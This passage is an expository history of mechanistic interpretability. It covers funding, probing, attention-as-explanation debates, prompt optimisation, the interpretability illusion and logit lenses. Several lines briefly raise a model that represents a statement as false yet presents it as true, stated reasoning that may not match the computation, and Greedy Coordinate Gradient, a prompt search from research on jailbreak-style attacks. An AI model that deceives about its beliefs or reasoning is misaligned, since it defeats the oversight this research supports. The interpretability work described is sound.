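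Saphra's essay argued that researchers who study a single kind of data risk mistaking its peculiarities for general facts about learning. Images, for example, are continuous and geometric, while text consists of separate symbols. The same criticism applies to a field that studies only language models, and Saphra did not ask for them to become the new default. Researchers still disagree about how much attention images deserve.

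### New people and new money

In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours that the study of circuits was "a pretty niche thing" and advised newcomers to read the Circuits thread, which was about image networks. The ready-made notebooks he recommended in the call for proposals were also for image networks. By December 2022, newcomers could start with transformers instead, using a forum guide called *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*.

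Training programmes brought in many of these newcomers. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has been a main route into interpretability since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. In autumn 2022, Redwood Research invited applications for REMIX, a programme on mechanistic interpretability in Berkeley. Student societies at leading universities discussed the subject over free meals. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the new researchers came because they believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger.

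Grant funding also shifted towards language models. Olah contributed to a 2021 call from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much work on AI risk. The call, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, offered academics, companies and independent researchers up to $1 million over up to two years. Open Philanthropy later recommended $562,128 over two years for David Bau's research at Northeastern University on interpreting large language models. Bau had led Network Dissection, the automatic method for labelling neurons in image networks. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offers between $300,000 and $1 million for projects on deceptive behaviour in AI models, with large language models among its key research areas.

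Open models let researchers with modest budgets do useful work. Anyone could download the weights of GPT-2, for instance. Olah pointed out in 2021 that one organisation could pay to train a model and many others could then study it. This partly offset the problem of access, although the available models were usually not the largest.

### How much was fashion?

A sceptic could explain the move without scientific reasons, by saying that GPT-3 made language models fashionable, wealthy donors paid people to study them, and students went where the money and supervisors were. Saphra and Wiegreffe give a similar explanation for why established language researchers adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability": "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." They also expect that many researchers might leave, and some of the money might disappear, if people concerned about AI risk lost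 faith in the approach.

This account explains the field's later growth much better than the start of the move. Olah and his colleagues had left OpenAI and started Anthropic before the 2021 call for proposals, which closed in January 2022, after their first paper had appeared, so grants from that call can't have caused their decision. Anthropic did need money from the beginning, and Olah said it was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on computing. But Jaan Tallinn, who led its first funding round, cared a great deal about AI safety and was funding a plan the founders already had.

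Tallinn's role also shows why it is hard to weigh funding against concern about risk. Donors funded interpretability because the arguments about risk convinced them, and the same arguments had convinced many of the people they funded. Money could greatly increase the number of researchers who were motivated by risk, but it could also attract people who cared little about risk and needed a job, and we can't tell these groups apart from a list of grants.

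Part of the apparent move came from researchers who hadn't switched from image networks. Many newcomers started with language models, and others had studied them for years before calling their work mechanistic. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there had been no project comparable to the Circuits thread for transformers or language models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe reply that language researchers were already pursuing similar aims. When those researchers adopted the term "mechanistic", the field seemed to shift further towards language. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to that older community and have an interest in its getting credit, but their point about names doesn't depend on that.

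On this evidence, concern about large models best explains why Olah's group moved to transformers, and the group's ties to the people who built GPT-3 made the move feasible. Fashion and funding probably had much to do with how many people followed and how quickly.

### The questions about language models

The call for proposals gave researchers more specific aims than understanding a whole model. For example, Olah asked what determines whether a model produces true or false statements, and how far it represents the beliefs and emotions of the people in a dialogue. He also asked how a model learns from its prompt, partly because some possible mechanisms worried him. The model might search for ways to achieve some goal, in which case its developers would want to know the goal.

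Four of the questions below are simplified versions of questions in the call. The questions about planning and stated reasoning were not on Olah's list and became prominent later, as people began to use models that write out intermediate steps before answering.

- How does a model learn to do a task from material in its prompt when none of its weights change?
- What are the units of meaning inside a model, if a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things?
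- Where does a model keep the facts it has learned, and can people read them without having to trust its answers?
- Does a model plan what it will write later, or does it only ever work out the next token?
- When a model explains its reasoning in words, does the explanation match the computation that produced the answer?
- Could a model internally represent that a statement is false and still present it to someone as true?

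## What was already known about the insides of language models?

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, had been looking inside language models for years when Olah's group turned to transformers in 2021. Barez and colleagues trace such work back to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman followed the activations of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. By 2018 interest was high enough to support a regular workshop, BlackboxNLP, and in 2020 the main NLP conference gave interpretability its own track.

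### Readable cells in recurrent networks

A recurrent network predicts what comes next from its state, a list of numbers that has to hold anything from earlier in the text that still matters. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They used LSTMs, recurrent networks with memory cells whose values can persist over many steps, and tracked individual cells as the networks processed the text. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line ended. Another cell grew more active as the code became more deeply indented.

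Karpathy and colleagues found a cell that switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for a passage of about 230 characters, even though the training algorithm could trace errors back through only 100. They suggested that the cell had developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. They presented selected examples, so their results show that readable cells exist but not how common they are.

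In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a unit that tracked something more abstract, whether a review was positive or negative. They trained a network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, again only to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte). When they fitted a simple classifier to the units' activations to separate positive reviews from negative ones, they noticed that a single unit carried most of the information about sentiment. This unit alone was enough to classify 92.30 per cent of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units.

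Radford and colleagues also held the unit at a fixed value while the network wrote reviews. With a positive value, the network wrote praise. With a negative value, it wrote mostly complaints, although one began "Great little item". So the unit tracked the sentiment of what the network read and also affected what it wrote.

### How a probe works

In 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Its attention heads can therefore use later words as well as earlier ones. So many people studied BERT that the work became known as BERTology. They often compared BERT with ELMo, a recurrent model from the same year.

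Much of this work used probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen property from a model's activations. To look for parts of speech, researchers run sentences through the model, record the activations for each word and train the probe to predict labels that people gave the words. The model's weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. With weights of (2, −1) for "noun" and (−1, 1) for "verb", for example, a word with activations (3, 1) scores 5 as a noun and −2 as a verb.

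In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the grammatical structure of whole sentences. Linguists draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the one it depends on. In "The chef cooked dinner", "The" depends on "chef", while "chef" and "dinner" depend on "cooked". "The" and "dinner" are therefore three links apart in the tree.

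The structural probe is a matrix B, a grid of weights that turns each word's activations h into a new list of numbers. Training adjusts B until the squared distance between any two words in the new space comes as close as possible to the number of links between them:

```
squared distance between words i and j = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))
```

The right-hand side means: subtract one word's activations from the other's, apply B, then square the resulting numbers and add them up. Suppose B places the four words like this:

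| Word | Position after applying B |
|---|---|
| cooked | (0, 0, 0) |
| chef | (1, 0, 0) |
| The | (1, 1, 0) |
| dinner | (0, 0, 1) |

"The" and "dinner" differ by (1, 1, −1), so their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the number of links between them in the tree. "Chef" and "dinner" differ by (1, 0, −1), which gives 2. Squared distances can match a tree perfectly because each link is a step of length one, perpendicular to all the others.

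For a new sentence, a program computes the distance between every pair of words and joins the words into a tree using the shortest links. From the activations of one layer of BERT's large version, Hewitt and Manning recovered 82.5 per cent of the links that linguists had drawn. Linking each word to the next would have recovered 48.9 per cent. Their best baseline, which passed ELMo's context-free word embeddings through a recurrent layer with random weights, reached 59.8 per cent. The gap between 59.8 and 82.5 can't come from the probe alone, since the probe was trained the same way in both cases. The trees also need only a small part of the activations' 1,024 dimensions, since letting B use more than 64 or 128 brought no improvement.

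### Did the model know the grammar, or did the probe learn it?

A powerful enough probe could score well by working out which word it is looking at and memorising that word's usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always be 17 and "runs" always 4. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can predict them only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity. They tried several probes for parts of speech on ELMo's first layer:

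| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were about equally accurate on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden neurons learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first.

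*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected to this control task, because it always gives "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. The best possible model for the control task only memorises labels, so the task is a strange comparison for grammar. However, researchers can design a control for the particular shortcut that concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on models that reason step by step, where a probe might infer the label from a state's position in the chain. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

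Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is there. The model may never use it.

### Attention heads that track grammar

Attention heads seemed to offer a more direct view, because attention weights show which words a model is copying from. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT's smaller version. They treated each head as a ready-made classifier and took its guess for any word to be the other word it attended to most. Given the direct object of a verb, one head in the eighth layer picked out the verb 86.8 per cent of the time, although nobody had trained BERT on grammar. Always guessing the word two places to the left would have been right 40.0 per cent of the time.

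Other attention heads linked nouns to their articles, or later mentions of a person to earlier ones. But no single head handled grammar as a whole, and Clark and colleagues stressed that for many relations the best head did barely better than a simple guess. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) lists further studies, including searches for heads that track which words a negation applies to.

Clark and colleagues also found that in BERT's middle layers, more than half of all attention went to a marker that separates passages in the input. Gradients showed that changing the amount of attention on this marker hardly affected BERT's output, so a large attention weight can have little effect. They speculated that heads attend to the marker when their function doesn't apply. For instance, the head for direct objects mostly attended to it when the current word wasn't a noun.

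### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, many papers had presented attention weights as explanations. They highlighted the most heavily weighted words in a text, assuming that these words were responsible for the answer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this assumption, mainly on LSTMs followed by a single attention layer. The LSTM produces a state for each word, and the attention layer takes a weighted average of these states.

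Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed. On IMDb film reviews, the correlation between the attention and gradient rankings was about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the LSTM caused the lower correlation, because its state at each word also contains information from the surrounding words.

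Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", yet the model gave the same output. Since both sets of weights produced that output, they argued, it is misleading to say that the model reached its verdict because of "waste".

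Very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Suppose an LSTM spreads the evidence for its prediction over three states that contribute −4, −5 and −4 to the score. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of −4.1, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. But in hospital notes on patients with diabetes, where a few words determined the answer, moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

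Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations Jain and Wallace had found but not their experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights a trained model computed with others set by hand, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models whose attention weights were always equal. On two tasks of sorting news by topic, these models did almost as well as ordinary ones, so attention was hardly needed and the tasks couldn't show whether it explained anything. They also trained the same model from eight different random starts to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied a great deal for hospital notes on patients without diabetes, which made the altered weights look less remarkable.

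Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, but the weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the original ones, they gave them to a simple network that processed each word without its context. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

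| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (Stanford) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they must carry some information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse on every task except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one. Jain and Wallace had also allowed for several plausible explanations, but thought a model should then highlight all of them. The dispute was therefore partly about what an explanation has to do.

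Later, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that training a model to attend differently worked for classification but failed for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tasks with only two possible answers may have made attention look more arbitrary than it is. These findings don't settle the matter for transformers, but a transformer mixes information between positions at every layer, so the suspicion about LSTM states applies at least as strongly. After the first layer, a model attending to the position of "waste" draws on whatever information earlier layers have gathered there.

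### Did the newcomers reinvent this work?

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic interpretability researchers moved into language without engaging with the researchers already working there. Until mid-2023, most of the newcomers' research appeared on blogs and forums or circulated in chat groups, where many NLP researchers never saw it. Popular introductory guides began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022. When the newcomers started publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, criticised one paper for ignoring about five years of earlier work.

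The clearest example of earlier work is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a 2022 guide, Nanda credited it to a paper from that year, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Jesse Vig, Atticus Geiger and their respective colleagues had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. NLP researchers had also been using sparse coding, the idea behind later methods for separating features, since at least 2018.

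In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report the newcomers' reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour, but they don't name anyone who made it. In its strongest form, the reply is that NLP researchers had described correlations, while the newcomers wanted to trace a computation from input to output.

Some of the best-known earlier work found structure inside language models without testing whether the models used it. Hewitt and Manning recovered syntax trees from BERT's activations but didn't show that BERT used them, and Clark and colleagues matched attention heads to grammatical relations without switching any heads off. Other researchers did intervene. In 2017, Radford and colleagues changed the value of one unit in a language model, and the reviews it generated changed. In 2019, Elena Voita and others found causal evidence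 linking attention heads to syntax. Vig and his colleagues published their own interventions in 2020, so causal methods were in use before the newcomers arrived. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that much of the research now called mechanistic rarely mentions causes.

Showing that a component has an effect doesn't explain a computation from end to end. Setting the sentiment unit to a fixed value, for example, doesn't reveal how the network computes sentiment. The newcomers have a better claim to novelty here. Elhage and colleagues could follow a path through the weights from "Israel" to "Knesset", though only in a toy model. Even induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences and the group's best-known discovery in language models, aren't explained from end to end. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the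 repetition and how it turns the head's output into a prediction. They credit this work with explaining how pairs of heads interact, whereas earlier studies had described heads individually.

In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and others were already trying to recover the algorithms that neural networks learn. From recurrent networks they extracted finite-state automata, which are explicit lists of states and rules for moving between them. So the charge that newcomers to language models reinvented earlier work is convincing for several of their tools. It is weaker for their attempt to read a transformer's algorithm from its weights, where they contributed something new, though so far only on a small scale.

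### How far the two communities had merged by 2026

In 2023 BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel, where they discussed the divide. A year later Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that these researchers were submitting more work to general machine-learning conferences, but still not to the specialised NLP venues with similar aims.

By 2025, researchers had come to share methods more than vocabulary. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe a productive dialogue after the early clash and note that people often class probing as a mechanistic method, although it is much older than the term. They found that academics had not widely adopted the word "mechanistic". Their search of the research database Web of Science returned 23 publications from 2024 that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning".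 The search undercounts the field because the database leaves out blogs and many relevant papers don't use the term.

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues is a joint effort that includes Saphra and other researchers from the NLP side, such as Yanai Elazar and Hassan Sajjad. It says that scattered communities "increasingly converged" under the mechanistic label, and it discusses control tasks at length. Researchers who write a survey together probably get on better than most, so it may overstate how far the wider communities have merged. Its overview of the field still lists probing separately from mechanistic methods.

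## Which methods for image networks stopped working on language models?

Researchers studied InceptionV1 mainly by making images that strongly activated a neuron and by reading the weights between neurons they already understood. The first method is hard to use on any network that takes text as input, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts. Reading weights is harder in a transformer, even one trained on images, because of how attention and the residual stream work.

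### Gradient steps land between words

When feature visualisation makes a pixel slightly brighter, the result is still a valid image. In a language model, a program can also slightly change the numbers in a token's embedding, but the result almost never matches any token's embedding.

Take embeddings with two entries and a neuron whose activation is the first entry plus twice the second, so that the gradient is (1, 2). One step of size 1 from "tea" at (1, 0) leads to (2, 2), where the activation is 6. No token has that embedding, so the program has to choose an existing one:

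| Token | Embedding | Distance from (2, 2) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 2.2 | 1 |
| cup | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2 |
| milk | (0, 4) | 2.8 | 8 |

The nearest token is "cup", which activates the neuron only weakly. "Milk" would have been the best choice, but it is the furthest away.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes earlier attempts that ran into this problem. In 2018 Alex Bäuerle and James Wexler optimised embeddings for BERT and found that the real tokens nearest to the optimised embeddings could produce low activations. They also tried optimising a blend of tokens instead of choosing definite ones. This failed on BERT, although others had moderate success with smaller models.

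A program also can't try every prompt. There are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 3 × 10^30 years to test them all.

### Searching one token at a time

Thompson and colleagues had more success with a method from research on attacks, where people search for prompts that make a model produce objectionable text. This method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), keeps real tokens in the prompt at every step and uses the gradient only to decide which replacements to try. In the example above, replacing "tea" with "milk" changes the embedding by (−1, 4). Multiplying this by the gradient gives −1 + 8 = 7, exactly the rise in activation. In a real model the result is only an estimate, because the gradient changes between one token and the other. But a single backward calculation gives an estimate for every possible replacement,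 600,000 of them for a 12-token prompt. The program then runs the model on a few dozen promising candidates and keeps the best.

With no other constraint, this search usually produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for unlikely text:

```
score = activation − λ × average surprise per token
```

A token's surprise is high when the model gave it a low probability. The number λ sets how much fluency counts. The best λ varies from neuron to neuron, so the search used eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10.

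They tried this on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion weights. One neuron in its tenth layer responded strongly to phrases that introduce examples. The search found fairly natural prompts, such as "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", and stranger ones that combined "i.e." with "example". It also found that the misspelling "exmaple" activated the neuron. Discovering this without the search would have required a very large collection of text.

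However, the results depended heavily on each search's random starting point. In 60 searches for this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Only activations above 5 came almost entirely from phrases about examples, so someone who ran only one search could have missed the pattern. For another neuron, in the third layer, even the prompts that activated it most had no clear common theme.

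Thompson and colleagues also tested their method on random directions in the residual stream, comparing it with a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text. Their optimised prompts reached higher activations when any text was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when they limited the comparison to reasonably fluent prompts. Optimisation was therefore mainly useful for finding unusual text, which matters for learning how a model reacts to inputs unlike its training data.

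By 2026 the method had improved but was still difficult. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested four search methods on 486 directions in Google's Gemma 2 2B. These directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to separate a model's features. Their method builds several promising prompts from likely next tokens before replacing any tokens, and keeps the prompts in separate groups so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. It reached higher activations than GCG on 70.4 per cent of the directions. The method of Thompson and colleagues beat GCG on only 36.8 per cent, partly because it searched among variations of similar prompts while GCG optimised six independent ones.

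Cardoso and colleagues also examined why the search is so difficult. Replacements the gradient ranked highly were hardly more likely to help than lower-ranked ones on the shortlist, although they included a disproportionate share of the biggest improvements. Runs from the same starting prompt often ended at different activations, because the search got stuck at prompts that no single replacement could improve. Researchers had hoped that a penalty for unlikely text would make the results easier to understand, but it made no clear difference to people's ratings. Prompts that activated a direction more strongly than any text in the dataset were mostly interpretable, even when they were gibberish.

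The raters, one of whom was an author, had already seen an explanation of each direction and examples from the dataset, so their ratings measured whether they could recognise a known pattern in a prompt, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is feasible for language models, but they describe searching a dataset as the standard approach.

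### The interpretability illusion

Searching a dataset for strongly activating text avoids the problem of landing between words, but the results take longer to review than images do. A hundred small photographs fit on a screen, and a viewer can often see at once that most contain dogs. A hundred sentences of 20 words each take about eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the reader has to remember the early ones while looking for a pattern. Researchers are therefore tempted to look at only a few examples.

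Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) how misleading a few examples can be. They passed 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and recorded its final state at a marker that represents the whole sentence. This state is a list of 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron, although it is an entry in the residual stream, not a neuron in an MLP layer. Then they looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated a chosen neuron most.

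Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when tested on text from Quora. In Wikipedia, the sentences that activated it most were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940. In novels, they included one about a character taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a plausible explanation that failed on the other two.

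Other neurons behaved like this one. Two people looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-example sets, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow part of English. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from BERT's final state. Suppose that state had only two entries, and the neuron was the first one. The top Quora questions might lie around (5, 8) and the top Wikipedia sentences around (5, −8). Both groups have an activation of about 5, but their second entries are far apart, so the groups have little in common. Within each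 group, the sentences are close together. BERT tends to place similar sentences near each other, so each group appears to have a theme.

The readers contributed too. One reported patterns in 56 per cent of the cases they examined, while another found more patterns than cases.

Some directions had a more general meaning. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This happened within a single dataset for 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron-token pairs, but in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent. A consistent pattern in one dataset is therefore weak evidence of what a neuron does in general.

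The obvious remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses examples from a mixture of datasets and studies only neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Optimised prompts also reduce dependence on a dataset, which is one reason researchers keep working on feature visualisation despite its difficulties.

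The illusion may not be limited to text. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for it in images, where a narrow collection of photographs could mislead in the same way. The transformer may also contribute to the illusion, because they examined single entries of its residual stream.

### What a weight means in a transformer

In InceptionV1, the grid of weights between two curve detectors shows the shape of a curve, because each weight corresponds to a relative position. Elhage and colleagues explain that an MLP neuron in a transformer instead has one set of input weights for information from its own position and another for each attention head that brings in information from elsewhere. Since the text determines where a head copies from, these weights don't form a picture.

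A convolution is a special case of attention in which each head always copies from the same relative position, such as the previous token. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads that mostly did this, and other researchers found many in vision transformers. The method of reading grids could still work for these heads. It fails for heads that depend on the content of the input, whether that input is text or an image.

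The weights that determine where a head copies from raise another difficulty. In an ordinary layer, each weight multiplies one number. The score that an attention head computes for a pair of positions has the form

```
score = xᵀ W y
```

where x is the residual stream at the current position, y is the residual stream at an earlier one and W is a grid of weights. Every weight multiplies an entry of x and an entry of y. If x is (1, 2), y is (3, 1) and the only non-zero weight, 0.5, connects the second entry of x to the first entry of y, the score is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. If the second entry of x drops to 0, the score becomes 0, however large y is. The weight therefore describes how two things interact, whereas a weight in the car circuit describes how strongly a wheel detector affects the car neuron. Mathematicians call this a bilinear form. It was unusual in circuit work before transformers, though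 Goh and colleagues had studied similar interactions between images and text in CLIP.

### Why entries in the residual stream need not mean anything

To interpret a weight, researchers also have to know what the activations it connects represent. In InceptionV1, they could start with single neurons. But Elhage and colleagues argued that there is no reason to expect individual entries of a transformer's residual stream to have a meaning. In their terms, the residual stream has no privileged basis.

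Their argument is that one can rotate the residual stream without changing what the model does. Let the stream at some position be (2, 1), and let a layer add (0, 1), which gives (2, 2). A later layer reads this with weights (1, 3) and gets 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 8. Now give everything a quarter turn, which changes any pair (a, b) to (−b, a):

| | Original | After the quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
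| What the layer adds | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| New residual stream | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Weights of the later layer | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| What the later layer reads | 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 8 | −2 × −3 + 2 × 1 = 8 |

The stream has changed from (2, 2) to (−2, 2), but the later layer reads the same value and so does the same thing with it. This works for any rotation R, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles:

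```
(Rw)ᵀ(Rx) = wᵀRᵀRx = wᵀx
```

Here x is the residual stream, and w are the weights applied to it. If one entry of x represented "this text is about music" before the rotation, the same information could be spread over hundreds of entries afterwards, even though the model's predictions would be exactly the same.

The argument doesn't apply to neurons followed by ReLU. ReLU leaves (2, 1) alone, but it turns the rotated version, (−1, 2), into (0, 2), which loses information. The individual axes therefore matter, which gives a network some reason to line up its features with them. Neurons in InceptionV1 and in a transformer's MLP layers have this property, although many of the MLP neurons turned out to be polysemantic.

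This fits another result from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who tested random directions in BERT's final state as well as single entries. Both readers found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, almost the same as for single entries. If single entries were the natural units of meaning, the readers should have found patterns more often for them than for random directions.

### Trained models favour some entries anyway

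The rotation argument shows that a model could use any set of axes equally well, but not that training is equally likely to produce any of them. Tim Dettmers had found that certain entries in the residual streams of large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found the same kind of outlier in a model with 200 million weights. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 entries sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would spread over all the entries, each receiving about 1/36 of its size (1/√1,280).

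The researchers first considered a normalisation step that transformers apply before each layer, because its usual form depends slightly on the axes. They replaced it with a form that doesn't, and the outliers remained. No step of the modified model depended on the axes, so they could use it to test the rotation argument. When they rotated all the weights that read from or write to the residual stream, the loss hardly changed. So the model didn't need its original axes, and something in training must have favoured them.

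Rounding errors during training could have caused the outliers in the residual stream, since computers store numbers with limited precision. To test this, the researchers trained models with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned just as well as the ordinary model, and the outliers disappeared from the residual stream, which made rounding an unlikely cause.

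That left Adam, the training algorithm. Adam adjusts each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. If two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, whereas Adam moves both about equally. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient has two components of about 7, and Adam again takes equal steps along both axes. In the original axes, that step moves only the first weight. So Adam's path depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent.

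Elhage, Lasenby and Olah said that they couldn't rule out causes other than Adam for the outliers. A later LessWrong post that builds on their work, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, attributes them to Adam without that caveat. Whatever their cause, the outliers don't make the residual stream readable one entry at a time. They show that the axes have some influence on what a model learns, but an entry with extreme values may still help represent many features.

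### Turning intermediate states into words

Text has one great advantage over images. People can read both the tokens a language model starts with and the tokens it scores at the end. To get those scores, the model multiplies the residual stream by a grid of weights called the unembedding matrix, W_U. The residual stream has the same number of entries after every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the same matrix earlier:

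```
scores after layer i = W_U x_i
```

In 2020 the LessWrong user nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 and described the results in *interpreting GPT*, calling the method the logit lens (a "logit" is a token's score). In practice, researchers also apply the model's final normalisation step before multiplying.

In a simplified example, a model has read a text about Israel and has to continue after "K". W_U scores "ing" as twice the first entry of the residual stream and "nes" as twice the second. If the stream starts as (1, 0), "ing" scores 2 and "nes" scores 0, so the logit lens gives "King". If an attention head then adds (0, 2), the stream becomes (1, 2) and "nes" scores 4, so the lens gives "Knes", the beginning of "Knesset". A researcher can find the layer where the prediction changed without training a probe or deciding in advance what to look for.

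The logit lens depends on the architecture as well as on text. Its output is meaningful only if early layers already represent their provisional prediction in a form that W_U can decode. An additive residual stream makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one version of GPT-Neo, its output was unreadable before layer 21. Even in models where the lens seems to work, layers may represent the same feature differently, so a strange prediction might mean only that the lens decoded the state incorrectly.

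The tuned lens tries to correct for this. For each layer, researchers train a small linear transformation that converts the residual stream into the form the last layer would use, and then apply W_U. They train it to match the model's final prediction while the model's own weights stay fixed. Its predictions tend to approach the final one smoothly from layer to layer. But like a probe, the transformation may learn to use clues to the final answer that the model itself doesn't use at that layer.

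The logit lens decodes the residual stream as a whole. Because the residual stream is a sum, Elhage and colleagues preferred to multiply out the weights and see how much each head or neuron had contributed to a token's score.

Both lenses only predict tokens, but a state may also contain information that matters much later in the text. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list three newer methods that try to describe more of the state. The Jacobian lens, named after the mathematical term for a table of derivatives, aims to decode what they call "computational dispositions". Patchscopes inserts an intermediate state into a separate prompt and lets the model put the contents into words. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, so a researcher can ask about a state in plain English. Answers in sentences are easier to understand than a list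 of likely tokens but harder to check, because a language model can produce a plausible description whether or not it matches the state.

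## How do attention heads work, and do they explain in-context learning?

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting the neurons of MLP layers, so they analysed models that had attention layers but no MLP layers. They found a way to translate an attention head's weights into statements about words. They also found a possible answer to one of Olah's questions, how a model learns from its prompt when none of its weights change.

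### Where a head copies from and what it copies

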